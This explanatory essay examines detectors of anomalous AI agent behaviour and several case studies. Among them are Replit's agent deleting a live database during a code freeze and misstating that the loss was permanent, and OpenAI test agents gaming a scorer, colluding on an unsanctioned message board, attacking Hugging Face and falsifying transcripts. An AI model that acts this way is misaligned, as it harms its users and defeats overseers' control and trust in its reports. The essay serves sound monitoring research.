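The action looks ordinary on its own, but the sequence looks unusual if the agent skipped a backup check it had always made before, and the resources look unusual if no agent had ever changed that folder. Whitelisting compares the start and end states, so it ignores differences between scripts that have the same effect, but it also misses an agent that sends the records to a stranger and leaves the server unchanged. Bisimulation would cover all of these cases in principle, but it requires the probability of every outcome, which no one knows.

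A case can be new because of who it affects, even when the method is familiar. In a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents deceived someone outside the test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute had never before seen unprompted deception so severe "targeted at a real person". The institute points out that it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often publicly available agents do this.

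### Detectors for agent trajectories

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares two descriptions of the same agent sessions. One records the name of each tool, a number computed from the agent's input to it, and the length of the reply. The other uses embeddings of the inputs and replies. The main dataset covers 80 tasks, such as managing files and searching the web. It has 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker changed what the agent sent to its tools, what the tools sent back, or both.

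Zavrak scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. With tool names and lengths, the score was 0.64. With embeddings, it was between 0.89 and 0.975, depending on the program. The attacks mostly changed the content of the calls rather than the choice of tools. The program with the highest score pooled the embeddings from each session, so it ignored the order of the calls.

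Small changes were much harder to detect. In one run, a detector caught 87% of the sessions where the attacker had changed both inputs and replies, but only 37% of the 57 sessions where just the inputs had changed. Replacing one file path with another may barely change an embedding, even when the choice of folder matters a lot.

When the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the score for tool names and lengths rose from 0.64 to 0.90. Zavrak attributes this to detectors memorising which tools each task uses. A company that tests a detector only on its usual tasks could therefore greatly overestimate how well the detector will work on others.

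The highest-scoring program caught 93% of the attacks and flagged 7% of the normal sessions. If one session in 1,000 were an attack, it would correctly flag 93 of every 100,000 sessions and wrongly flag about 7,100. On a second dataset, similar programs flagged between 21% and 31% of normal sessions. All of them had trained on labelled attacks, so they learned to recognise attacks rather than unfamiliar behaviour in general. The attacked sessions in the main dataset also came from a single model and the normal ones from eight, so the programs may have partly recognised that model's style.

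*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from normal trajectories alone. One test agent reads a patient's symptoms, recommends hospital departments and fetches a checklist from each. The detector learns from past trajectories which tools have to come first and which can run in either order. It then splits each trajectory into short units. A patient with ankle pain and anxiety might need orthopaedics and psychiatry, which gives one unit for each department. A new combination of departments therefore counts as familiar if each unit appeared in past trajectories.

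A language model then writes conditions for each unit, for example that patients with knee or arm pain go to orthopaedics. The detector flags a trajectory if it contains an unknown unit or fails a condition, as when the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, the detector caught 289 of 300 abnormal trajectories from the clinic agent, while DeepSeek-V3 on its own caught 233. The published figures imply that the detector also raised about 10 false alarms in 300 normal trajectories. In a security exercise at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 sequences that testers had tampered with.

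These results don't show how the detector would treat a useful new method. Liu and colleagues define any trajectory that breaks the known structure as abnormal. Their benchmark includes unseen malicious trajectories and familiar-looking abnormal ones, but has no category for unseen harmless ones, such as the new storage script. Their method also adds relationships between tools but never removes them, so if a bad trajectory got into the training record, the detector would keep treating its structure as normal.

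A detector also has to act in time. Zavrak's detector works only after the session has ended. The one in *TrajAD* (2026) checks each step and can stop the agent before the next one, but the check comes too late if the step was an irreversible deletion. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a model that takes 32 milliseconds per check, compared with more than half a second for a language model acting as judge. The model is fast enough to check a plan before the agent carries it out, although its accuracy figures come from synthetic benchmarks.

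### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database of business contacts. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which relied on his account.

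The command would have looked familiar, because developers often delete test data. A monitor with access only to the command couldn't have distinguished a test database from a live one, but a description of the resources could have made the difference clear. The change between the start and end states would also have stood out, because building an app's front end shouldn't empty its database. But a monitor could have detected that change only after the deletion, unless it had first run the command on a copy of the database.

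The code freeze made deleting the live database forbidden as well as unusual. A lock on the database would have prevented the deletion without any need to measure novelty. Comparing the agent with its own recent behaviour might even have made things worse, because by the ninth day it had a record of ignoring instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin had already complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites" before the deletion.

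Reversibility is harder to judge. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. But The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to an account in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Yet an AI-generated entry in the OECD's public incident database, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), mentions "permanent data loss". A detector trained on such entries, or a monitor that relied on the agent's own statement, would wrongly classify the deletion as irreversible.

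The deletion used a familiar command on an unfamiliar target, and it was less final than it first appeared. The most useful information was that the database was live and under a freeze, and a monitor could have had it before the command ran.

### The group that broke into Hugging Face

A year later, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of them, each meant to work alone. Some broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group, and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

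Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. They found one another and started sharing information on an unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, which began on 11 July. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

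Any single command would have been weak evidence of trouble, because the test asked agents to break into software. Hacking was also ordinary in earlier attempts at such tests. A monitor that tracked which resources agents used should have detected when they turned to another company's systems, which had nothing to do with their tasks, but only on 11 July. It could easily have missed the message board, because the agents communicated through an internal service that they had permission to use for something else.

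OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, so even the first message between them was unusual. A monitor that recorded which agents were exchanging information could have raised an alarm on 8 July, three days before the attack, without judging whether any message was dangerous.

METR found that the group also reached milestones none of its agents could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it instructed often passed work on. Nine of 30 randomly chosen trajectories included work that traced back to that agent. A reviewer who read only one of those nine might have seen a small job and missed the project it belonged to.

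As with the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, a change too small to notice in one case can be obvious across many. Suppose a monitor measures how much time each agent spends on something other than its task. One agent half a standard deviation above the usual level is unremarkable, since about 31% of ordinary agents are at least that high. But if 700 agents are half a standard deviation above it on average, and agents normally vary independently, their average is about 13 standard errors above the usual level. Agents given the same broken task wouldn't vary independently, so a real monitor would need to allow for harmless shared causes.

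By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents using the board were taking part in the attack, so comparing each agent with the others would have been a mistake. A forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* quotes a passage about an agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to participate. Using the other agents as the reference distribution would have made this refusal the anomaly.

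A monitor also depends on accurate records. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, always on a small scale. Checking the transcripts against a separate record that the agents couldn't change would reduce this problem.

OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. Records of how the public uses OpenAI's released models would therefore have been a poor guide to the prototype's behaviour. It is also unclear how new the group's behaviour was to OpenAI, because METR's investigation didn't cover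 earlier incidents the company had seen during training.

### Familiar attacks on a new scale

Sometimes only the quantity is new, not the method or the group. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools weren't new to attackers either. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run.

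Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. A detector that compared methods would classify these attacks as entirely familiar, but it might flag them as highly unusual if it counted attempts per hour instead.

Making more attempts can change the consequences of an attack even if the method stays the same. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a forgotten password. A person who makes 100 attempts a week has about a 1% chance of finding it that week. An agent that makes 100,000 attempts in the same time is almost certain to find it. A company that had reasonably tolerated the weakness for years would now lose the password within days, even though it had seen the same kind of attack many times.

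The NCSC treats scale as a warning sign. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it recommends limiting how many requests each account can make and watching for unusual volumes. It also suggests planting fake credentials where no legitimate user would look. A single attempt to use one is suspicious, so this catches slow attackers as well as fast ones. That may become important, because the NCSC expects that future tools could be quieter. Its judgement that nothing was new may not last long, since a week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

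Figures from Japan's privacy regulator show a sudden change in scale. The table gives the number of reported data breaches caused by unauthorised access, from the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). I added the daily averages.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
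| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and nine times the spring average. No single report would have shown this increase. A baseline that moved forward each month might also have hidden the gradual rise over the summer.

But one attack can produce several reports. The Commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same event. The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* describes attackers using one supplier to reach dozens of companies. If ten such attacks produced 50 reports each, the other 330 reports would still amount to about 21 a day, twice September's rate. A few large breaches could therefore explain much of the jump, but probably not all of it.

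The figures also don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. *Double Trouble*, an English account of the Japanese data, says only that many of the breaches are thought to have involved AI. The Commission counted reports and didn't record which tools the attackers used. The NCSC's finding makes AI a plausible cause, but the finding is about another country and includes no comparable count.

### The uneventful trajectories

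These cases all became public because something went wrong. They are useful for learning how failures happen, but a poor basis for choosing a detector, which must also avoid flagging harmless work.

A feature found in every disaster studied can still be a poor warning sign if it is also common in harmless work. Suppose investigators study 20 disasters and find that the agent had changed a live database in all of them. If 2% of a million harmless trajectories also include such a change, an alarm based on it will sound 20,000 times for harmless work and 20 times for disasters. The case reports cover only the disasters, so the number of false alarms can't be estimated from them. False alarms are a realistic concern, since Zavrak cites an earlier detector that flagged two thirds of harmless traces.

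METR's investigation was unusually thorough, but has the same gap. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR's transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board. METR therefore couldn't tell from them how many of the others also hit an impossible task, looked for a way to cheat and gave up. It also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

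Hindsight makes it easy to find something unusual. In the earlier example of a detector with 100 features, about a quarter of ordinary cases had a large deviation in at least one feature. An investigator who starts with a disaster will therefore often find a "warning sign" that had nothing to do with it. My judgements about which descriptions would have caught the Replit deletion and the Hugging Face attack have the same weakness, because I made them knowing what happened.

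METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would help establish causes. To find out whether a description makes a good alarm, a company would need to settle on its wording in advance, apply it to all its agents' trajectories over some period, and have people check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged ones.

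### Agents that are supposed to surprise people

A company may object that it pays for agents because they find solutions its staff wouldn't. Even on the message board, a few agents did useful work by looking for legitimate solutions to their tasks. On the eighth day, Lemkin still valued Replit's agent as a source of ideas, despite his complaints. A monitor that stopped everything unusual would have stopped some of what he liked.

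One answer is to let agents choose their methods but limit what they can access. The new storage script could then run on a copy of the server, and only a change to the original files would need approval. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that official guidance from Britain and its allies on using agents also warns against overly broad access and notes that agents may act faster than people can review their actions.

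This doesn't remove the conflict. Strict limits on access would probably have saved Lemkin's database, but they would also stop an agent from repairing a live database at night when nobody is available to approve the change. And the agents at OpenAI found a new use for access that somebody had considered harmless. A company that wants its agents to work in teams also can't raise an alarm for every message between them. To recognise a conversation that shouldn't be happening, it would first have to decide which agents may talk to each other and about what.
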